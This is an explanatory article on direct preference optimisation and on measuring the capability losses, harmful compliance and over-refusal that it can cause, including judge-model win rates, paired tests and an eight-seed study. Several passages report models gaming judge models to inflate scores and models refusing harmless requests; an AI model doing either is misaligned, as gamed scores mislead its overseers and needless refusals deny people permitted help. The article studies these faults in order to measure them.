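# Capability and safety regressions under direct preference optimisation: how to measure them and trade them off

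## What direct preference optimisation does and what counts as a regression

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Training makes the model favour the chosen answer over the rejected one more than it did before. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

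DPO comes late in a model's training. A developer first pretrains the model on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model then learns to imitate good answers to prompts. The model saved at the end of this stage is called the SFT checkpoint. Imitation gives the model one target per prompt, which suits some tasks badly. In open-ended writing, the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) notes, "a single reference response is rarely the unique optimum". A preference pair only has to record which of two answers is better, and people often find it easier to make that judgement than to write a perfect answer.

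After DPO, human and AI judges usually prefer the new model's answers to the old one's. But the same training can make the model worse at mathematics or more likely to help with harmful requests, and a developer who looks only at the judges' preferences can miss these regressions.

### From preference pairs to a loss

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback with OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts, using answers written by hired labellers. They then trained a separate reward model to predict which answers labellers would rank higher, and finally adjusted the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning so that its answers scored well with the reward model. In its usual form, that last step maximises

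$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is an answer, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to that answer. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a score for the answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the SFT checkpoint. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers the model generates. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. The objective includes the penalty because a reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and because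 without it the model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. A smaller beta makes differences in reward matter more. At a beta of 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, one extra unit of reward makes an answer about 22,000 times more likely relative to the others. At 0.5, which they used for summarisation, the factor is about 7.

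Computing $Z(x)$ is hopeless in practice, since it runs over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues got round it by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

They then assumed that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. Under this model, the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Both answers are to the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same in both rewards and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Replacing $\pi^{*}$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, then leaves each answer's implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the answer's probability under $\pi_\theta$ to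 its probability under the reference model.

$$\hat r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The implicit reward of the chosen answer $y_w$ minus that of the rejected answer $y_l$ is the margin, $m=\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)$. Ask for the weights that make the recorded preferences most probable, and the DPO loss results:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big].$$

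The average is now over the preference pairs in the training data. Training does not require a separate reward model or generate any text, and the core of the loss takes about four lines of code.

The penalty in the original objective averages over answers that the model would generate at that point in training, but the DPO loss evaluates the log-ratio only on two recorded answers per prompt. Beta therefore expresses how far the model is meant to move from the reference model, but does not limit how far it actually moves.

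### A loss that constrains only a difference

When training starts, the model is identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards and the margin are zero. The loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693 (logarithms are natural throughout). With beta set to 0.1, we can compare two ways of reaching the same margin.

| Change in log-probability, chosen answer | Change in log-probability, rejected answer | Implicit rewards | Margin | Loss | Chosen answer is now |
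|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.693 | as likely as before |
| +20 | −20 | 2 and −2 | 4 | 0.018 | about 485 million times more likely |
| −10 | −50 | −1 and −5 | 4 | 0.018 | about 22,000 times less likely |

The last two rows have the same loss, the quantity that training minimises, even though the answer people preferred has become far less likely in the last row.

These factors apply to whole answers, so the change per token is much smaller. Over an answer of 200 tokens, a fall of 10 in log-probability makes each token about 5% less likely on average. But the model's probabilities must still add up to one, so if both answers in the pair lose probability, other answers gain it, and the loss has no term for those answers. In *Lecture 6* of an online course on post-training, Lambert describes a DPO run on a small Olmo model in which the margin widened while the log-probability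 of the chosen answers drifted down. This fall is known as likelihood displacement.

The gradient of the loss, which sets the direction and size of each training step, pushes up the log-probability of the chosen answer in each pair and pushes down that of the rejected one. A weight of $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ scales the whole step. It is 0.5 at the start and 0.018 at a margin of 4, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly soon have little effect on training. Rafailov and colleagues consider this weighting essential. In their experiments, a method that raised one answer's probability and lowered the other's without this weighting produced summaries that broke down into the word "when" repeated over and over. The weighting slows the downward push on rejected answers, but it doesn't prevent the probability of chosen answers from falling.

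The margin can also improve without any change in behaviour. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes three attempts to use DPO to stop the model from complying with harmful requests. In the second, the margin reached 1.0 and the model ranked nearly every training pair correctly, but the answers it generated did not change. None of the three attempts worked, which the report attributes to a strong prior towards complying combined with too little data. Given that explanation and the model's size, the result may not carry over to larger runs. It still shows why developers need to read generated answers even when the training curves look good.

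### On-policy and off-policy pairs

The choice of answers in the pairs matters because the loss directly involves only those answers. Rafailov and colleagues outlined a procedure in which the reference model generates both answers and people then label them. These pairs are on-policy, at least at the start of training, because the answers come from the model being trained. Off-policy pairs come from other models or from people. They are cheaper, because anyone can download a public dataset, but much of the training then goes into changing the probability of answers that the model would hardly ever have given. When the SFT model behind a dataset was not available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned their reference model on the chosen answers to narrow the gap between the two models.

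Online DPO samples new answers from the current model during training. *Ministral 3* (2026), the report on a family of small models from the French company Mistral, describes sampling two answers per prompt and ranking them with a reward model. It reports that this method matched human preferences clearly better than either SFT alone or DPO on a fixed dataset, but this result doesn't show how the method affected compliance with harmful requests. For safety pairs, Index SLM's developers compared refusals written by people with refusals they had induced the SFT model to write, and used the model's refusals as the chosen answers.

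Off-policy pairs can still work well. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) reports an experiment on Tülu 3 8B, an open model that solved 76.0% of the problems in a school mathematics test. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model of about equal skill lowered the score to 70.3%, and fine-tuning on answers from a much weaker model lowered it to 46.4%. DPO with the first model's answers as chosen and the second's as rejected raised the score to 81.5%. DPO let the model learn from the difference in quality between the two answers, which it could not do by imitating either set.

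### Regressions, and why a win rate can hide them

A capability regression is a drop in performance from the SFT checkpoint to the DPO model on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. A safety regression is a rise in harmful compliance between the same two models. The usual measure is the harmful compliance rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model answers in a way that helps with the harm.

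Over-refusal is the opposite fault, in which a model refuses a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer process because the request contains the word "kill". Over-refusal needs its own measurement because a model that refuses everything has a harmful compliance rate of zero. A fall in that rate is an improvement only if refusals of harmless requests have not risen with it.

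A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a human or model judge prefers one model's answer to another's. It can rise while capability and safety both get worse, largely because of which prompts are chosen. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the requests that OpenAI's customers sent to early InstructGPT models, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. A judge comparing two poems won't notice that the model has got worse at arithmetic. Harmful requests may be rarer still. Suppose that 20 prompts in a test of 1,000 are harmful, and that the DPO model wins 60% of the other 980. It could comply with all 20 harmful requests, lose all 20 comparisons, and still have a win rate of 58.8%.

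Judges also reward things other than correctness. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4, when simply asked to pick the better summary, favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. In one of their examples, a user asked for help with an essay on the American civil rights movement. The DPO model's answer dated the movement from the 1950s to the 1980s, credited it with a large role in its own rise, and continued until it reached the length limit. GPT-4 preferred this answer to a short reply that asked what the essay was about, citing the longer answer's more detailed information.

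With harmful requests, the labels themselves may favour the less safe response. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user when producing training data, and to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. The resulting models followed most instructions, including harmful ones, and when told to be toxic they produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 did. On a test of toxic continuations, the SFT model was the least toxic, but labellers liked its output least. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that its answers there were simply very short or broken, but the example still shows that the same models can rank in opposite orders on preference and safety.

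### The SFT checkpoint as baseline

Both kinds of regression are changes from the SFT checkpoint, where DPO begins, so comparing the DPO model with that checkpoint isolates the effect of DPO. A comparison with the pretrained model would also include the effects of supervised fine-tuning, and a comparison with another developer's model would include every other difference between the two models.

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two open Swiss models that went through reinforcement learning between SFT and DPO, so their like-for-like baseline is the checkpoint after reinforcement learning. Anyone can make this comparison because the team released a checkpoint for each stage. When developers run DPO several times in a row, each round normally uses the previous round's model as its reference. A one-point loss looks negligible in each round but adds up to three points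 after three rounds. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), a study of such sequences, lets the reference model shift during training but measures the margins of every stage against one fixed model.

A model that regresses little from its SFT checkpoint is not necessarily a good final model. Geng and Lambert report from their work on open models that one SFT checkpoint could score below another and still end up well ahead of it after DPO. Comparing a model with its SFT checkpoint shows what DPO changed, but choosing a model to release also requires comparing the finished models with each other.

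### The alignment tax

Concern about such losses predates DPO. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) used the term "alignment tax" for the capability that a model loses when its developer trains it towards human preferences, and argued that people are less likely to adopt a safer model if it does worse at tasks they need. Ouyang and colleagues had found that InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension (the SQuAD and DROP tests), on choosing plausible sentence endings (HellaSwag) and on translation from French to English. Because they compared it with GPT-3, these losses reflect supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together. To reduce them, they added the term $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}[\log\pi(x)]$ to the reinforcement learning objective, which rewards the model for assigning high probability to pretraining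 text; $\gamma$ sets the strength of that reward. Labellers liked the resulting models about as much as those trained without it. The losses shrank on every test and the HellaSwag score rose above GPT-3's, though reading comprehension and translation still lagged. Ouyang and colleagues also tried raising beta to hold the model closer to its starting point, but this lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored performance on SQuAD or DROP. The standard DPO loss contains nothing like the pretraining term.

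### Where DPO stands in 2025 and 2026

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how the stages after pretraining have changed. In 2024 Llama 3 went through six rounds of SFT and DPO with no online reinforcement learning, and Tülu 3 set a pattern that many open models still follow: SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the answer is right. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) follows that order, with data and checkpoints released for each stage.

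New reports continued to describe DPO through 2026. *Jais 2* (2026) describes a family of Arabic-centred models trained with DPO on more than 200,000 pairs, and reports better instruction following and a higher win rate. Index SLM used over 100,000 pairs, with a beta of 0.1 and a single pass through the data. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a stage of online DPO that reduced to 3.8% the share of answers that never stop. Apertus 1.5 applied DPO after RLVR rather than before it.

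Elsewhere, reinforcement learning has taken over. Mellum 2's developers went straight from SFT to RLVR. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program could check the answer to every prompt, so they did not need a learned reward model, which would have introduced errors. DeepSeek R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning central to post-training in January 2025, and Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 followed SFT with reinforcement learning in 2026. DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra use a newer method. Their developers train ten or more specialist models, then train one general model to match the relevant specialist token by token on answers the general model generates.

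Lambert, who worked on both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, calls DPO a path to a solid model "but not to the best model", and thinks that most large laboratories have the engineers to use methods that can produce better models. When RLVR follows DPO, it may restore the mathematics and coding performance that DPO reduced, but leave a rise in harmful compliance unchanged because no program was checking for it. The finished model's scores are then a poor measure of what DPO did, which can only be determined by comparing the checkpoints from just before and just after that stage.

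## Measuring win rates and capability loss

Once the scores are in, a regression is easy to explain away. A developer can drop the benchmark that fell, loosen the marking rule, or decide that two points never mattered. To prevent this, the developer should settle five things before training starts:

1. The baseline, normally the SFT checkpoint. It should answer the same prompts as the DPO model, with the same template, sampling settings and hardware.
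2. The tasks, including some that the preference pairs do not cover.
3. The scorer, which is the program or judge that marks each answer, together with its rules for finding the final answer in the text.
4. The tolerated loss on each task, in percentage points.
5. The number of training seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the pairs, so several seeds show how far the result depends on chance.

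A win rate cannot replace the capability tests. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) found that judge models' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of world knowledge, safety or instruction following.

### How judge tests compute a win rate

The best-known tests use a judge model to compare each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes one such test, AlpacaEval, which has 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo is given the tested model's answer and GPT-4 Turbo's in random order, and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model that matches the baseline gets 50%.

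Arena-Hard uses harder prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) selected 500 prompts from 200,000 that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The judge writes its own answer first, then gives one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. It judges every pair twice, with the order swapped, giving 1,000 judgements per model. A Bradley–Terry model turns these into a score, and repeatedly resampling the judgements gives a confidence interval. Version 2.0 has 500 hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, with a separate baseline model for each set, according to *JudgeArena* (2026).

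These leaderboards compare every model with the same baseline model, which can be a poor way to compare an SFT checkpoint with its DPO version. If the baseline beats both on nearly every prompt, few prompts can show a difference between them. The developer can instead run the same prompts with the SFT checkpoint as the baseline, and have the judge see each pair of responses in both orders.

### Length and style

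*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that models trained with DPO learn to write longer answers, and that both human annotators and judge models tend to favour them. A win rate can therefore rise because the answers got longer.

Dubois and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. They told GPT-4 Turbo to answer with as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the win rate was 22.9%. To correct for length, they fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preference from three things:

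$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\Big((\theta_m-\theta_b)+\phi\,\tanh\!\big(\Delta L/s\big)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

The first term is the difference in general strength between the tested model $m$ and the baseline $b$. In the second, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi$ is how strongly the judge favours longer answers. The tanh function levels off, so extra length has less effect as the difference grows. The third term allows for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of instruction $x$, which may affect the two models differently. After fitting, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted probabilities. This estimates the win rate the model would have had if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

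With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% across the same instructions. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The models that dropped furthest in the ranking were open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

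Arena-Hard corrects for formatting as well as length. When Li and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to give more detail, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. After the correction, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the default version 41.7. The method came from Chatbot Arena. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, added length and the numbers of Markdown headers, bold passages and lists to the regression behind the rankings. Length had by far the largest effect. Later corrections add other variables, such as emoji and emotional tone in Arena's *Sentiment Control* and the time an answer takes to load in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

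All these corrections are estimated from observed answers, so they can also remove real merit. A longer answer to a reasoning question may be better because it includes the reasoning. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs both long and short answers from a model to estimate the effect of length. A DPO model that has stopped writing short answers provides little data for that estimate. The correction also changes only the total and leaves each individual verdict as it was, as *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) observes. A developer should report the raw win rate, the corrected one and the average answer length together. If the raw rate has risen by ten points, the corrected one by two, and the answers have doubled in length, most of the apparent gain probably comes from length.

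### Newer judges have different biases

Advice from 2023 and 2024 about judge models is partly out of date. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports the same bias tests on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. The tests measured the share of verdicts that changed when something irrelevant was altered, minus the share that changed when the same prompt was sent again. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for the two older judges, but at most 6% for any newer judge.

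GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, but the 2026 judges penalised them. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, all five newer judges switched to the worse one too often. A wordy DPO model may therefore get a win rate that is too high from an old judge and too low from a new one, and a length correction fitted to one judge's verdicts doesn't carry over to another's. The newer judges were at least as sensitive as the old ones to an emotional tone or an invented citation. However, a language model wrote the padded and emotional versions and may also have made the answers less clear, so some of the changed verdicts may have been justified.

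The same tests show roughly how noisy the judges are. On 439 questions from public DPO datasets, the 2026 judges agreed with the dataset's label 72% to 80% of the time, and changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts when given the same prompt again. Some of the disagreement is probably due to the labels, since a rejected answer in these datasets can be as good as the chosen one. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight cheaper judges that return only a probability for each option; the 2026 language models cost about 37 times as much. All eight cheaper judges were sensitive to the order of the answers, so a developer who uses one should run it in both orders and average the results.

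A model can learn to exploit a judge in ways that controlling for length and formatting does not correct. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained with a judge model's verdicts as the reward. After style correction, one of them came second on both parts of Arena-Hard 2.0, with 86.2% on the hard prompts and 90.8% on creative writing. An 8B model is unlikely to have become that good at hard software and mathematics questions. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), a fixed reply that ignored the question reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval. These results are a reason to evaluate DPO models with a different judge from the one that labelled their preference pairs.

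### Which capabilities to test

The tests should first cover what the model is meant to do. For a general assistant, that means mathematics, code, factual knowledge, reading comprehension, following instructions in ways a program can check, and any languages its users write in. If other software will read the output, the tests should also cover exact formats such as tool calls and fixed labels, because training on preference pairs full of long, well-formatted answers may make the model less likely to produce these short, plain outputs.

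The test should include some tasks that are absent from the preference data, because the DPO loss does nothing to preserve performance on them. A test made only of tasks like those in the preference pairs will mostly measure what training was meant to improve.

Small tests give imprecise scores. HumanEval, a popular set of Python problems, has 164 items. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 3 points, so a single score could be off by 6 points. Large tests can also be less precise than their size suggests. DROP has 9,622 reading questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several questions wrong. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on DROP.

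Miller also suggests reducing the noise from randomness in the answers by having the model answer each question several times and averaging the marks. In one of his examples, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. He advises against lowering the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are) just to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under test.

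### Errors in the scorer

A scorer has to extract the final answer from a model's output before marking it, and this step can affect the score more than the training does. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, scored the same outputs from one model on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, using two extraction rules, and got an accuracy of 23.2% with one and 56.6% with the other. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that reviewers checked the first 100 GSM8K questions in HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks, and found about 30 of them invalid, nearly all because of faulty grading.

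DPO is especially likely to cause scoring errors because it changes how a model writes. Suppose the SFT checkpoint always ends with the answer alone, and the DPO model adds a closing sentence that contains another number. A scorer that takes the last number in the text will record a loss in mathematics even if the model's answers are still correct. The scorer can also record a false gain if it can't parse the SFT checkpoint's answers and DPO fixes their format.

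The scorer should therefore record unreadable answers separately from wrong ones, and someone should read a sample of the items where the two models' marks differ. Whether a format error counts as a real loss depends on the use. A person can understand "1" where the key has "Item 1", but a program that expects an exact string may fail. The developer should decide beforehand whether to count format errors and apply the same rule to both models.

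### Comparing the two models item by item

Suppose that the SFT checkpoint gets 1,002 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K's test set right (76.0%) and the DPO model gets 976 right (74.0%). The table below sorts the problems by whether each model got them right.

| | DPO model right | DPO model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint right | 912 | 90 | 1,002 |
| SFT checkpoint wrong | 64 | 253 | 317 |
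| Total | 976 | 343 | 1,319 |

The DPO model lost 90 answers and gained 64. With $b=90$, $c=64$ and $n=1319$, the loss $d$ and its standard error are

$$d=\frac{b-c}{n}=0.0197,\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n}-d^2\right)}=0.0094.$$

The 95% interval, $d\pm1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$, corresponds to a loss of 0.1 to 3.8 points. It narrowly excludes zero, so there is fair evidence of a real loss.

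An unpaired comparison would have missed this. It uses only the two totals, as if each model had taken a different test. Its standard error is 1.7 points, and its interval runs from a gain of 1.3 points to a loss of 5.3. Most of the extra width comes from chance variation in the difficulty of the sampled problems, which affects both models equally and cancels in the paired comparison. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) calculate in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that the unpaired method overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 in typical comparisons between a model and a slightly altered copy.

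They recommend McNemar's test (1947), which uses only the problems that one model solved and the other did not. If DPO had not affected accuracy, each of the 154 changed answers would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and the chance of 90 or more losses would be about 2%. The 912 problems that both models solved and the 253 that neither solved do not affect the result, so a developer short of computing time can leave out items that are very unlikely to change.

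The net loss of 26 here came from 154 changed answers. In 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals, Singh found that the typical number of changed items was about five times the net change. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of these comparisons, but in 128 of those 145 they got different items right. Because DPO, unlike compression, does not aim to leave a model as it was, an unchanged score after DPO may hide at least as many changed answers.

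Kübler and colleagues point out that a model can answer the same question differently on different hardware or in a different batch, even at a temperature of zero. Running the SFT checkpoint twice shows roughly how many answers change from noise alone. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a test of this kind and cites work by Messing that found standard errors in typical evaluations were 40% to 60% too small. Kübler and colleagues released a script for these calculations that works with a common evaluation program, and *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons.

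### Showing that a loss is small enough

To support a claim that capability survived, the developer needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the change is smaller than a limit fixed in advance. Finding no significant loss isn't enough, because a test with too few items can miss even a large loss. The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a loss as large as the limit and one against a gain as large. The model passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies within the limits.

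In the GSM8K example, the 90% interval for the loss runs from 0.4 to 3.5 points, so the model passes with a limit of 5 points and fails with a limit of 3. Failing means that these data can't rule out a loss of more than 3 points, not that the loss is that large. Passing is compatible with the result of McNemar's test, since a loss can be real and still be tolerable. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models on English and Korean puzzles, found four models with a detectable difference between the languages, all of which passed an equivalence test with a generous limit of 10 points.

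The limit also has to be set before anyone sees the interval. Otherwise, someone could choose a limit of 5 in this example and claim success. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none stated a numerical limit in advance.

The number of items needed depends on how often the two models disagree. If $p$ is that share and $m$ is the limit, then

$$n\approx p\left(\frac{1.645+z}{m}\right)^{2},$$

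where $z$ sets the chance of passing when there is no true change. Singh uses a $z$ of 0.84 and describes this as an 80% chance. With no true change, however, the estimate can stray towards either limit, so the real chance is 60%. An 80% chance requires a $z$ of 1.28 and about 39% more items. For a limit of 2 points and the typical disagreement in Singh's data, that raises the requirement on GSM8K from 1,184 problems to about 1,640, more than the test contains.

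If the model has truly lost some capability, the test needs more problems to show that the loss is below the limit, because the two are closer together. In the example, where 11.7% of answers changed, a true loss of 2 points means that an 80% chance of passing takes about 800 problems with a limit of 5 points and about 7,200 with a limit of 3. A developer who wants to set a strict limit on the loss in mathematics should expect to combine several tests to get enough problems.

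### An eight-seed study of a 4B model

All these intervals describe one trained model. Training again with another seed may produce different capability losses. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, addressed this by running DPO eight times on Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters.

The SFT checkpoint had learned to handle questions about reports that US companies file with the financial regulator. Yuan trained it on 549 preference pairs. In 378 of them, the chosen answer was a long analysis and the rejected one was a shortened version without figures or dates. In the other 171, the rejected answer called the wrong software tool. The loss compared probabilities per token, so that length alone would not favour long answers. It also included a retention term, which rewards the model for keeping the chosen answer likely.

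Yuan tested three tasks with 160 items each. In the extraction task, the model must give a company's ticker symbol, a section and a date in a fixed format. In the JSON task, it must write a tool call correctly. In the routing task, it must sort a question into one of five categories and output only the label. The preference pairs covered tool calls but neither of the other tasks. A task passed if its 90% intervals across seeds and across items both stayed within 5 points of the baseline, and at least seven of the eight seeds did so individually. Yuan fixed these rules after pilot runs on two of the seeds, but excluding those two does not change which tasks passed.

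| Task | SFT checkpoint | After DPO | Change | 90% interval across seeds | 90% interval across items | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.5% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −2.1 to +1.0 | −1.8 to +0.9 | Yes |
| JSON | 98.75% | 95.2% | −3.52 | −4.6 to −2.5 | −5.3 to −2.0 | Not shown |
| Routing | 93.75% | 63.6% | −30.16 | −35.7 to −24.7 | −34.9 to −25.5 | No |

The JSON task failed narrowly, and only on the interval across items. The eight models lost 45 answers in total on just 17 items, and five of those items accounted for 28 of the losses. Another set of questions might have contained more or fewer such items, and an interval across seeds does not capture that variation. The seeds mattered more for routing, where the loss ranged from 17 to 45 points. A single run would have shown serious damage but given a poor estimate of its size.

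In the pilot, extraction accuracy seemed to collapse partway through training because the scorer required an exact match and the model had begun to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Before the main runs, Yuan changed the rule to accept both. At the worst point in those runs, average accuracy was 98.8% under the corrected rule and would have been 61.6% under exact matching.

Routing accuracy did collapse. It had already fallen to 85% after 20 of the 180 training steps. It was 82% when the margin reached 1 and 59% when it reached 3, then recovered slightly to 64%. Around a margin of 3, the model invented labels such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2" or otherwise broke the format in about 20% of its answers. That share later halved, but the share of valid but wrong labels kept rising, from 15% to 26%, so the partial recovery came only from fewer format errors. Yuan saved too few checkpoints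 to locate the low point exactly, and used no warm-up (a gradual increase in the size of the training steps), which may explain some of the early drop.

Other developers cannot adopt the margins of 1 and 3 as warning levels, because these values are per-token, unlike those of standard DPO, and depend on numerical precision. The final margin was about 7 with the 4-bit weights used in training and 3 with the original 16-bit weights. The damage was also not visible in the margin on held-out preference pairs, which was almost as large as on the training pairs. That would normally be a good sign.

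At least 96% of the final margin came from making rejected answers less likely, while the chosen answers stayed about as likely as before. Keeping the chosen answers likely was therefore not enough to protect routing. But Yuan did not do a run without the retention term, so it is unclear whether the term reduced the damage. Yuan suggests that routing suffered most because a bare label is so unlike the long analyses in the preference pairs. Three tasks are too few to test this explanation, and extraction had another advantage, since at least 81 of its 160 items shared a company and section with the preference data.

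The study is narrow in other ways. Yuan trained small added weights in 8 of the model's 32 layers, equal to 0.034% of its parameters, on artificial pairs that were easy to tell apart, and ran no refusal tests. All eight runs used the same SFT checkpoint and the same pairs, so their spread doesn't show how results would vary with other data. The losses may differ in size in larger models or under full training. The contrast between extraction and routing is still useful for planning an evaluation. Neither task appeared in the preference data, and a developer who had tested only extraction would have released a model that misroutes more than a third of its questions.

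## Measuring harmful compliance and over-refusal

A model that refused every request would get the best possible score on refusal rate alone, so a developer needs to measure at least the share of harmful requests the model complies with (the harmful compliance rate) and the share of harmless requests it refuses (the over-refusal rate).

Models can have almost any combination of over-refusal and harmful compliance rates. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both rates on 21 open models. On one test, Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.3% of the harmless requests but complied with 29.7% of the harmful ones. Qwen2.5-7B had low rates of both (0.8% and 0.2%).

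Al Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.03 between harmful compliance and over-refusal, but this result depends on a single outlier, Airavata. Without it, their published figures give a correlation of about −0.4, so models that refused more harmless requests tended to comply with fewer harmful ones. Their conclusion that one rate is essentially no help in predicting the other is therefore too strong. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) had found a much tighter link across 32 older models, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. A developer should expect some trade-off, but can't work out one rate from the other.

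A model can respond to a harmful request without refusing or helping, for example by correcting a false claim in it, so the harmful compliance rate can be lower than 100% minus the refusal rate. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore used three labels: refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance.

### What the main tests contain

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has ten harmful requests on each of 44 topics, to correct an imbalance in earlier datasets, which had many prompts about fraud and few about self-harm. A judge model labels each answer as fulfilment or refusal by its content, so an answer that apologises and then gives the help counts as fulfilment, while one that begins with "Sure" but contains nothing useful counts as a refusal. Some of the topics are contentious. For example, SORRY-Bench counts legal advice as fulfilment of an unsafe request, although most models will give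 it. Developers should therefore report results on the topics their own policy forbids separately from the rest.

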